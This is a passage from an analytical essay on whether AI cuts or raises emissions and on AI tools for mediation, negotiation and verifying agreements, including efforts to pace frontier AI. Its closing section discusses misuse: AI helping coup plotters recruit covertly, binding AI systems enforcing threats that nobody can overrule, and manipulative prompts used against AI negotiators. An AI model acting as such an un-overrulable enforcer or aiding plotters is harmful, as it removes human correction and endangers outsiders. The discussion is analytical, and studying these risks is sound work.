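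That top figure requires substitutes to become as cheap as ordinary meat and dairy in every category and to take half the market within nine years. AI may well help to find proteins with better taste and texture, but it will do less to build the factories or persuade people who like beef to switch. The estimate also depends on people replacing meat with the substitutes rather than eating both.

Without food, the savings are 2.3–2.4 GtCO2e, which is still more than the worst case for data centres. But three-quarters of that depends on the assumption that AI can raise the load factor of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. A load factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce running at full power all the time. AI can't change how much wind or sun a farm gets, so most of the gain would have to come from using power that grid operators now turn away, and from better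 maintenance and control. Using the power now turned away would supply the whole 20% only if it made up a sixth of all solar and wind power. With a gain of 5%, the saving from power would fall to about 0.45 GtCO2e, and the total without food to about 1 GtCO2e, well inside the range for data centres.

### What data centres emit

The IEA expects much lower emissions from data centres than Stern and colleagues' worst case. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the power sector's total.

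That 0.35 Gt is slightly below the bottom of Stern and colleagues' range. Their calculation used some faster growth paths and held electricity emissions factors at 2022 levels. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also find a modest direct effect. Using the climate simulator En-ROADS, they expect AI and data centres to add about a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100, according to MIT Sloan.

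The growth of data centres also changes what power companies build. The IEA estimates that gas plants on data centre sites could have 15–27 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. But technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Their planned purchases from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in a year, though the first of these reactors will probably not run until around 2030. These deals give some support to Huang's claim that AI will speed up investment in clean energy, but they don't show that the investment will supply more power than the data centres consume.

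### When savings lead to more consumption

A rebound effect is extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Suppose a delivery company burns 100 litres of diesel a day, and AI finds routes that cut the fuel needed for each delivery by 20%. The company would burn 80 litres if the number of deliveries stayed the same. But deliveries are cheaper, so customers order 10% more of them, and fuel use rises to 88 litres. The company spends its savings on other things, which cause as much carbon dioxide as burning another 3 litres. The total is equivalent to 91 litres, so emissions fall by 9% instead of 20%.

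The 8 extra litres for deliveries are a direct rebound, and the 3 litres' worth of other spending is an indirect one. If customers had ordered 25% more deliveries, the direct rebound would have cancelled the whole saving. With any larger increase, the efficiency gain would have raised total fuel use, which is known as Jevons' paradox.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that researchers misjudge AI's climate footprint if they count only direct emissions, and that whether efficiency lowers total emissions also depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms. Stern and colleagues left rebound effects out of their estimate. They point out that a rebound can also be good for the climate, for instance if a factory uses the energy it saves to run carbon capture equipment. But a company usually has a stronger reason to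 sell more of its product than to capture carbon without being paid for it.

AI's electricity use shows that demand can grow faster than efficiency improves. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If they had used all of it on the same kinds of task, they would have done at least 15 times as much work. Much of it probably went to harder tasks, such as making a video or running an AI agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Not all of this growth is a rebound from efficiency, since people also use AI more because it has become more capable. Still, efficiency alone looks like a poor way to limit AI's emissions. MIT Sloan reports that in Sterman and Turliuk's simulations, even a fourfold drop in AI's energy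 intensity barely reduces warming without new climate policy.

Economists have measured rebound effects for cars and home heating for decades. There is much less evidence on AI's rebound effects, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues list their size as a research gap.

### Economic growth against energy savings

AI could also raise emissions by making the world richer. The IEA used modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which AI makes the world economy 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA estimates that the extra activity would raise energy demand by 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 exajoules (about 1,700–5,300 TWh). Its summary gives the increase as 1–4%, which looks more like the range for the economy than the range for energy.

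The possible savings are similar in size. The IEA estimates that if companies and households widely adopted existing AI tools, they could save about 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the energy that reaches final users, and as much as Indonesia uses now. With these savings, energy use would be 7.5 exajoules lower if growth added 6 exajoules of demand, but 5.5 higher if growth added 19. Data centres would add a few more exajoules in either case. A direct rebound as large as the delivery company's would shrink the savings to about 8 exajoules.

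The IEA warns against combining these figures into a single net effect, because some are much more reliable than others. It bases the data centre projection on equipment shipments and the tracking of individual projects. It extrapolates the savings from case studies, and the growth figures depend on guesses about how quickly companies adopt AI.

The full savings from AI seem harder to achieve than AI-driven growth. A company has good reason to use AI if it speeds up its accounting, but many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on physical equipment, so they may prefer a new power line to software that would make it unnecessary. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and open electricity data policies cover only 10% of the world's consumption. The IEA nevertheless finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more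 than AI-driven growth does, so government policy could outweigh that growth.

Faster economic growth would matter more over a longer period. Sterman and Turliuk simulate a world economy that AI eventually makes 25% larger. Expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, an increase about three times as large as the direct effect of AI and data centres.

### Cheaper oil and gas

Stern and colleagues also left out AI's use in high-emission industries. The clearest case is oil and gas, where companies were early customers for the chips that AI now depends on. *Counting own goals* (2026) notes that one of the first uses of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics chips, was processing geological surveys.

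AI now helps these companies choose where to drill and get more out of existing fields. Boston Consulting Group says that processing a three-dimensional seismic survey, which used to take a year, can now take about two weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. DIGIT, a technology news site, cites IEA estimates that AI can increase technically recoverable reserves by 5% and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%. Goldman Sachs estimates a larger saving in the United States, where AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells by about 30% and add 10–30 billion barrels to recoverable reserves, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.

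Some of the forecasts are hard to believe. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has suggested that AI could help extract another 470 billion to 1,000 billion barrels of oil from existing fields by 2050. *Counting own goals* converts this into emissions of 7.8–16.6 GtCO2e a year and calls the estimates "unrealistic, or even absurd". The higher estimate is equivalent to 38 billion extra barrels a year, which would roughly double current world oil production.

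When AI helps one company pump more oil, world consumption rises by less than the extra output, because the added supply lowers the price slightly and some rivals pump less. If the company pumps 100 more barrels and its rivals cut back by 60, consumption rises by only 40. An estimate of the effect on the climate therefore has to include the whole market.

In August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine and colleagues published an estimate of how AI's use in the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries would affect emissions. The Alpines used to work at Microsoft and now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which wants technology companies to take responsibility for the fossil fuels they help produce. The team fed estimates of AI's effect on productivity in both industries into a model of the world economy and ran 64 scenarios. When AI raised productivity in both, emissions rose by 0.47–1.8 Gt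 of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 1.2–4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, emphasises that this is 3.3 to 13.3 times what data centres emit now. But the Alpines matched their model to the IEA's projections for 2035, in which data centres emit about 350 million tonnes. The extra emissions would be 1.3 to 5 times that, so drilling would still be a bigger problem than data centres.

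Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did nothing for fossil fuel productivity. Inside Climate News reports that emissions would stay flat if AI improved renewable energy four to five times as much as it improved oil and gas. The scenarios evidently didn't include an advantage that large, which makes the finding less conclusive than it sounds, because such an advantage is possible for a young industry whose costs are still falling. The productivity figures may also be as inflated as many of the climate promises in Joshi's audit if they are based on the hopes of companies that sell AI to drillers.

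The American Petroleum Institute replied that the industry was producing more energy while reducing emissions. That may be true of emissions from leaks and drilling fuel, but most of the carbon dioxide from oil comes from customers burning it. Brian Janous, who once worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now develops data centres, gave Axios a better reply. He thinks clean technology will win anyway, so people should concentrate on using AI to help it. If he is right, drillers will find fewer buyers for the extra oil, though cheaper oil would also delay the shift to clean technology.

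### How much of the potential has to come true

Subtracting data centres' forecast emissions from AI's potential savings does not give a forecast of its net effect, because the savings that Stern and colleagues and the IEA describe assume that people adopt AI tools very widely. The 350 million tonnes from data centres is what the IEA expects on present trends. The oil and gas figures compare a modelled world with AI to one without it, and TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) cautions that they are not measured emissions.

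It is more useful to calculate what share of the potential emissions cuts people must achieve for AI to cut as much as it emits. The table uses two estimates of the potential cuts, Stern and colleagues' lower estimate of 3.2 Gt and an IEA estimate of 1.4 Gt reported by the insurer Allianz in *Code, carbon, kilowatts*.

| Emissions to offset in 2035 | Share of Stern's lower estimate needed | Share of the IEA's estimate needed |
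|---|---|---|
| Data centres only (0.35 Gt) | 11% | 25% |
| Data centres and the low oil and gas estimate (0.82 Gt) | 26% | 59% |
| Data centres and the high oil and gas estimate (2.15 Gt) | 67% | More than all of it |

Offsetting the emissions from data centres looks achievable. Offsetting those from the drilling as well would be much harder, and might be impossible on the IEA's figures. The table also slightly favours AI, because it leaves out economic growth as a separate effect and because the Alpines have already subtracted some renewable energy gains that the savings estimates count again.

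Timing matters too, because data centres emit carbon dioxide now and most of the savings would come later. Sterman and Turliuk call the difference a carbon debt. Suppose AI adds 0.3 Gt a year for ten years and then saves a net 0.5 Gt a year. The debt reaches 3 Gt, and AI takes another six years to offset it. The planet is warmer in the meantime, and some of the damage, such as melted ice, would remain after that. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* makes a similar argument about data centres that expand faster than clean power. Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) puts the debt from a rapid build-out at almost 3 Gt. That is about four weeks of the world's energy-related emissions, which is significant but not decisive.

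### Fusion, new materials and carbon removal

All these savings estimates are for AI much like today's. The IEA counts only existing applications. Stern and colleagues include some discoveries, such as cheaper battery materials, but not what a more capable system might invent. This omission could be large, because the IEA estimates that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

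The best evidence so far comes from materials research. The IEA describes an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard method, reducing years of work to a few days. One candidate might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. Manufacturers still have to show that it survives thousands of charges and that they can make it cheaply, and AI has not sped up those stages nearly as much.

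Researchers also use AI to develop nuclear fusion, but the Alpines' model does not estimate the chance of a breakthrough in fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised them, told Axios, "I don't know how one would anticipate that and model it." Even a perfect fusion design would take a long time to matter. A one-gigawatt plant running almost constantly produces about 8 TWh a year, so supplying half of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030 would take around 2,000 plants. They would also have to compete with solar panels, which are already cheap.

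Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from ordinary air takes at least 0.13 megawatt-hours of energy, a physical limit that no invention can lower. Present machines need many times more. Even a perfect machine would need nearly 5,000 TWh to remove one year's energy-related emissions, about five times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. A superintelligence might make large-scale removal practical, but the machines would still need new power plants.

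Developing such a system might itself require building far more computers. In the IEA's scenarios, data centres use between 700 and 1,700 TWh of electricity in 2035, and the agency thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it now projects. In *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint*, Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues (2026) find that AI's electricity use rises about tenfold by 2050 in all their scenarios, despite large gains in efficiency.

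The effect on the climate would depend mostly on the source of the power. Suppose data centres used ten times the IEA's figure for 2030, or 9,500 TWh. If gas plants supplied all of it, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit 3.8 Gt a year. That is more than Stern and colleagues' lower estimate of the total emissions AI could save. If nuclear, wind and solar power supplied it instead, emissions would be a small fraction of the 3.8 Gt.

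Very fast economic growth could affect emissions even more than AI's computers do. The IEA cites a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI as capable as people makes the economy grow by 18% a year. Since 2000, energy demand has grown a little more than half as fast as the economy. If that ratio held, energy use would rise about 2.7-fold in ten years, and the world would have to cut the carbon released per unit of energy by 63% to keep emissions level. The ratio might not hold, since much of the growth could be in software, and a superintelligence might make clean energy spread far faster than it ever has. Nobody has a sound way to tell whether the growth in energy use or the spread of clean energy would affect emissions more.

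### The AI pledge at COP31

Governments have some influence over whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes, because they regulate power plants, data centres and drilling. A 2026 preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, concludes that digital technology can help or undermine efforts to limit warming to 2°C, depending on how governments steer it.

At the COP31 climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, the hosts launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. It asks signatories to power AI with more low-emission energy, design and buy AI systems responsibly, support reporting of their environmental impact, and provide money and computing power for climate uses, especially in poorer countries. None of these four areas covers AI's use in oil and gas production.

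The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, called AI "a double-edged sword" at the launch. He said that people could not be asked to accept higher bills and more pollution today in exchange for promises of a better future, according to eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026). The pledge had 80 endorsements by then, but only ten came from countries. The United States, China, the European Union, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed, though a business council whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had.

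The ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies, says that signatories commit to "measurable actions" and that yearly reviews until 2030 will ensure accountability. The pledge's text is much weaker, stating that its objectives "create no new obligations". Countries that want to go further can tick boxes in an annex, including one to "progressively" require AI infrastructure to run on low-emission energy. Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels called the pledge a distraction that could give technology companies a green stamp without requiring them to change. The World Resources Institute had also asked for more in October, in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). Better reporting would at least help replace some guesses about AI's emissions with measurements, but only if the companies that run the largest data centres take part.

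## Whether AI helps rivals reach and keep agreements

Advocates of coordination tools claim that AI could help governments reach and keep stronger agreements than the COP31 pledge. Researchers have tested parts of that claim, though mostly on volunteers with little at stake.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five wrote down their private opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the winners. Members then criticised the group's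 favourite, and the system revised it.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write a competing statement. These amateur mediators earned a bonus whenever their group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time.

In the main experiments, groups were also less divided after using the machine. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, equivalent to roughly four people in a hundred changing sides. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation rather than from AI.

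Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed nine national questions. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, but opinions on Brexit, probably the most entrenched dispute of the nine, did not change.

Endorsing a statement is very different from signing a treaty, because participants gave up nothing by endorsing one, while a government that signs a treaty may have to close coal plants or scrap missiles. A mediator that seeks wide approval may also get it through vague wording that commits nobody to anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's related objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation.

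DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that few empirical studies have tested how well such tools perform. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator but not the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some people don't want an AI mediator, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that certain groups are much less willing to accept one.

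Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used similar methods during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes their work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. The organisers ranked proposals partly by their support in the group that liked them least, so that a larger side could not outvote a smaller one. A language model turned the highest-ranked proposals into clear statements for a final vote. Ten statements, five of them addressed to world leaders, won at least 84% support on every side.

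This is impressive, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace and were mostly asking other people to make concessions. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the AI contributed. The method may still be useful to diplomats. Konya and colleagues note that the United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform, including some during ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

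### Bargaining and disputes

Mediation is harder when each side has something to lose by being honest. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried to reduce that problem by bringing in the mediator after the parties had made a deal. In their experiment, 344 people paired up to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, an AI interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

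A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the deadline until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to demand more. After that, the buyer can reveal it safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73, and the new terms mostly covered payment, timing and the transfer itself. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and those without it rated theirs at 4.9.

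Some of that satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed or from being told that an offer is good for both sides. The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of up to $3. But the result compares well with older negotiation software. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them.

Governments could use the same method to improve a treaty they have already signed, for instance by adding technical help or changing the timetable. It would not bring in countries that refused to sign, and it only partly avoids the incentive to mislead a mediator that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Governments also bargain repeatedly, so one that reveals a weakness after this year's deal could get worse terms in the next.

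In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied angrier negotiations, in which 164 people played an online seller quarreling with an AI buyer over a basketball shirt. An AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less negative after it spoke. One side still walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one.

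Those differences could easily be due to chance. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment could have missed an improvement of ten or even twenty percentage points. It is the closest of these studies to a hostile negotiation, and it shows that an AI can calm people down without necessarily getting them to agree. But the dispute was over a shirt, and the participants didn't have to reassure allies or face voters.

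### Cooperation between AI agents

If governments leave more of their bargaining to AI agents, those agents will have to cooperate with each other. In *CoopEval*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games that reward selfishness, even though everyone does better if all cooperate. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and another was a three-player version of the ten blocs' problem. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

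The researchers compared several arrangements over more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means the players did as badly as if all were selfish, and 1 means they did as well as if all cooperated. The last column gives the score after the more successful models have become more common, as they might if customers switched to them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
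|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players can see one another's records | 0.23–0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose their moves | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the gaps in their scores reflect how well the models used them. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that each score applies only to the version of an arrangement that was tested, and that another version might do better or worse.

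Contracts and mediation scored highest, but the game software carried them out automatically. A mediator could promise to cooperate only if everyone else had also handed over their moves, and nobody could then back out. This resembles the clause the ten blocs needed an AI to enforce, and no such authority exists over governments. Repetition is closer to real diplomacy because it needs no enforcer and governments deal with one another for decades. Its score of 0.59 is encouraging, but every player knew the payoffs and could see exactly what the others had done, which is rarely true of an arms race. The models also did best in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which fits the earlier argument that these tools will help two rivals more than many countries.

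In one climate simulation, the effect of promises between countries depended on the penalty for breaking them. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, trained four identical simulated countries by trial and error to set their own climate policies from 2016 to 2085. The countries could promise one another to cut methane. When breaking a promise carried no penalty, the combined cost of climate damage and climate policy was 88.2–89.5 units, more than the 87.1 they would have borne by making equal efforts. A small penalty reduced the cost to 85.1–85.9, although the countries still broke some promises. A medium penalty stopped the cheating. With a heavy penalty, the countries avoided ambitious promises, and the cost rose again to as much as 88.5.

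Barrett had warned that tough penalties would tempt countries to promise less, and the simulated countries learned to do so on their own. The researchers call the model a proof of concept, and they ran each version only three times. Real countries differ in wealth and power, and no system automatically penalizes them for every breach.

### What happens after a satellite finds a leak

Methane is a good real-world test of whether agreements fail for lack of verification. It is a powerful greenhouse gas, satellites can detect large leaks, and an oil or gas company can often sell the gas it stops leaking. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) notifies governments and companies of large leaks free of charge.

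AI has made it much faster to find methane leaks in satellite images. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025), which describes the detector inside MARS, reports that analysts used to search the images by hand, which was practical mainly for known sites. *AI helping UN detect methane emissions*, a July 2026 announcement from the UN information office UNRIC, says analysts can now process 12 to 15 times as much data. AI had flagged 80–85% of the confirmed leaks before an expert looked at them. That figure does not include leaks that both the AI and the experts missed.

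False alarms are a problem too. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) tested a different detector on 20,000 satellite scenes where NASA expected few leaks. The researchers judged 355 of its detections likely to be real leaks missing from the official catalogue, but could not confirm another 1,158. An inspector who accused a company after every such detection would soon lose credibility, so UNEP's analysts check each detection before sending an alert.

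Governments receive free alerts about methane leaks that an expert has already checked, and most of them do nothing with them. The share of alerts that get any response rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, according to OGN News, an oil and gas publication. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that it is still only 13%. UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80% of major leaks by 2030, and only ten countries now respond at that level.

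An alert can get a response without the leak being repaired. Baker, in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, counted 41 sources in 11 countries that had stopped leaking. By November the total was 46, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts by late 2025. One site can cause several alerts, so the totals for repairs and alerts do not give a repair rate, but repairs are clearly rare. UNEP counts replies and repairs as results, and it has no power to fine anyone.

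The climate benefit is real but easy to exaggerate. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) compares it to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. The 41 sources in Baker's count had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, equivalent to 33.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The car comparison seems to use methane's warming effect over 20 years, which is almost three times the effect Baker's conversion assumes. Both figures also describe past emissions from the leaks rather than a measured yearly saving.

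New Energy World quotes UNEP as saying that low response rates point to technical barriers in some countries and to a need to give methane more priority in others. Better tools can help with technical barriers, and the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* offers governments guidance on what to do with an alert. The problem is different when a government can fix a leak but doesn't make the effort.

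Many governments have also not promised enough. More than 150 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026), from the Austrian research institute IIASA, finds that governments' plans would cut emissions by 11% even if fully carried out. Even perfect monitoring of those plans would therefore leave the world far short of the pledge. Methane was high on the agenda at COP31, but *The Methane Emergency Is Not a False Alarm* (UCLA STOP Methane Project and Escudero, 2026) describes implementation there as scarce.

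AI monitoring has made some agreements easier to keep, and dozens of large methane leaks have stopped. But only 13% of verified alerts get a response, so a lack of verification is not the main obstacle. Methane is also an easy case, because fixing a leak usually costs much less than closing a power station and doesn't make a country vulnerable to its enemies.

### Agreements to slow AI

People who want to slow AI face a harder version of the same problem, because each company and country fears falling behind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They evidently thought the means of reaching and checking a pacing agreement did not yet exist.

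Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November, he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

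A law would solve part of the collective action problem without new technology. Each American company could slow down knowing that its American competitors had to do the same, and courts could punish any company that cheated. But foreign companies would not have to wait. Bostrom puts the current lead in AI at a few months, so a 90-day delay could use up much of it.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed the September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one.

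Coordination tools would not remove this obstacle and could make it worse, because a confidential AI that passed proposals between four competitors would look suspicious to antitrust lawyers. Clear rules from the government would help more. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

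Companies can't keep an agreement whose limits they don't know how to measure, however much they trust each other. Better tools might ease this problem. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

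Secrecy is another obstacle to agreements, because a company may not want a competitor or a foreign government to see how it trains its models. Human reviewers already partly solve this problem. METR's staff, for example, examined evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public. A secure AI auditor might do the same for companies in rival countries, where neither side would accept reviewers chosen by the other.

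Some objections to Amodei's plan are about who gains. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. An AI could estimate what the rules would cost a small company, but the company would still have to pay that cost.

The talks between the United States and China are further from an agreement. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the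 leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement included this.

An AI mediator could easily draft another sentence about human control that both presidents would endorse. An AI auditor would not be much use yet, because the two sides have not published a specific promise it could check.

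Whether better verification could lead to such a promise depends on what each government wants. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 5 to each government and an open race is worth 2. A government that races secretly while the other holds back gets 8, and its rival gets nothing. Both prefer mutual restraint to an open race, but neither dares to hold back first. If an auditor made secret racing impossible, they would have to choose between 5 and 2, and both would sign. But if one government expects to win an open race and values it at 6, it will refuse to sign even with a perfect auditor.

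Outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, and the governments may not know either. AI forecasting might help by providing evidence that a race would endanger the winner too, which could lower the race's value from 6 to 2. Forecasting is more promising than mediation when a government does not yet want a deal, but the government would have to believe the forecast.

### How coordination tools could be misused

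The antitrust suit illustrates a difficulty with coordination tools. Talks between competitors can produce a safety agreement or a conspiracy against their customers. The arrangements that made models cooperate in CoopEval might also help them fix prices. Tewolde says that researchers are still investigating whether such arrangements can support useful cooperation without encouraging collusion that harms outsiders.

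Plotting a coup is also a coordination problem. If each of ten conspirators independently has a 10% chance of betraying the plot, it has a 35% chance of staying secret. With three conspirators, the chance is 73%, so AI could help plotters by doing the work of the other seven. AI could also act as a confidential mediator, asking officers whether they would join if enough others did and revealing their names only once enough had agreed. This would remove much of the danger of recruiting people, a danger that now protects governments from coups.

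Binding commitments create opportunities for extortion. Suppose one country can do 10 units of damage to another while losing 1 itself, and demands 8 not to do it. The victim can normally refuse, because the attacker would lose by carrying out the threat. But if the attacker hands the decision to a system that will carry out the threat and that nobody can overrule, the victim loses less by giving in. The victim could protect itself with a system that never gives in. However, if each country installs its system before learning about the other's, the threat is carried out and both are worse off.

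A binding agreement can also preserve a mistake. Kaplan thinks that limits based on text prediction would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If he is right, companies could comply while making their models more capable in ways the limits did not measure. People could correct an ordinary treaty once they noticed the problem, but the flawed limits might remain in force for years if an AI enforced the treaty and nobody could overrule it.

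Mistakes are also harder to notice when everyone relies on the same model. If each side's adviser in a negotiation has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous loophole, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both sides use the same model, the figure could be as high as 10%. With two different models, it would probably fall somewhere in between, because developers train them on much of the same text. A popular AI mediator could also spread a bias across many discussions. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. People might welcome that extra weight in one discussion, but a popular mediator could apply it to all of them without anyone having voted for it.

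A rival could also manipulate an AI negotiator. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which people easily exploited AI negotiators with manipulative prompts. A foreign intelligence service would try much harder than the participants in that research.

Forethought's answer is to build only versions of these tools that favour defence, with safeguards such as audits and appeals heard by humans. It also expects better coordination to help the rest of society organise against price-fixers and plotters. That is plausible, but a coup needs to succeed only once, and a small group can often adopt a new tool faster than the public can.

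There is some evidence for individual safeguards. Human checks keep doubtful detections out of UNEP's alerts. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, at least one person rejected the AI's proposal in 10 of 75 pairs, so people do use a veto. But a veto protects only the negotiators, not outsiders such as the victims of a cartel or a coup. Making the negotiation public would protect outsiders better, but it would remove the confidentiality that encourages rivals to speak honestly.

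Safeguards against lock-in involve a similar trade-off. A treaty that expires every five years unless its members renew it limits the damage from a bad rule, but also gives each government a regular chance to leave.
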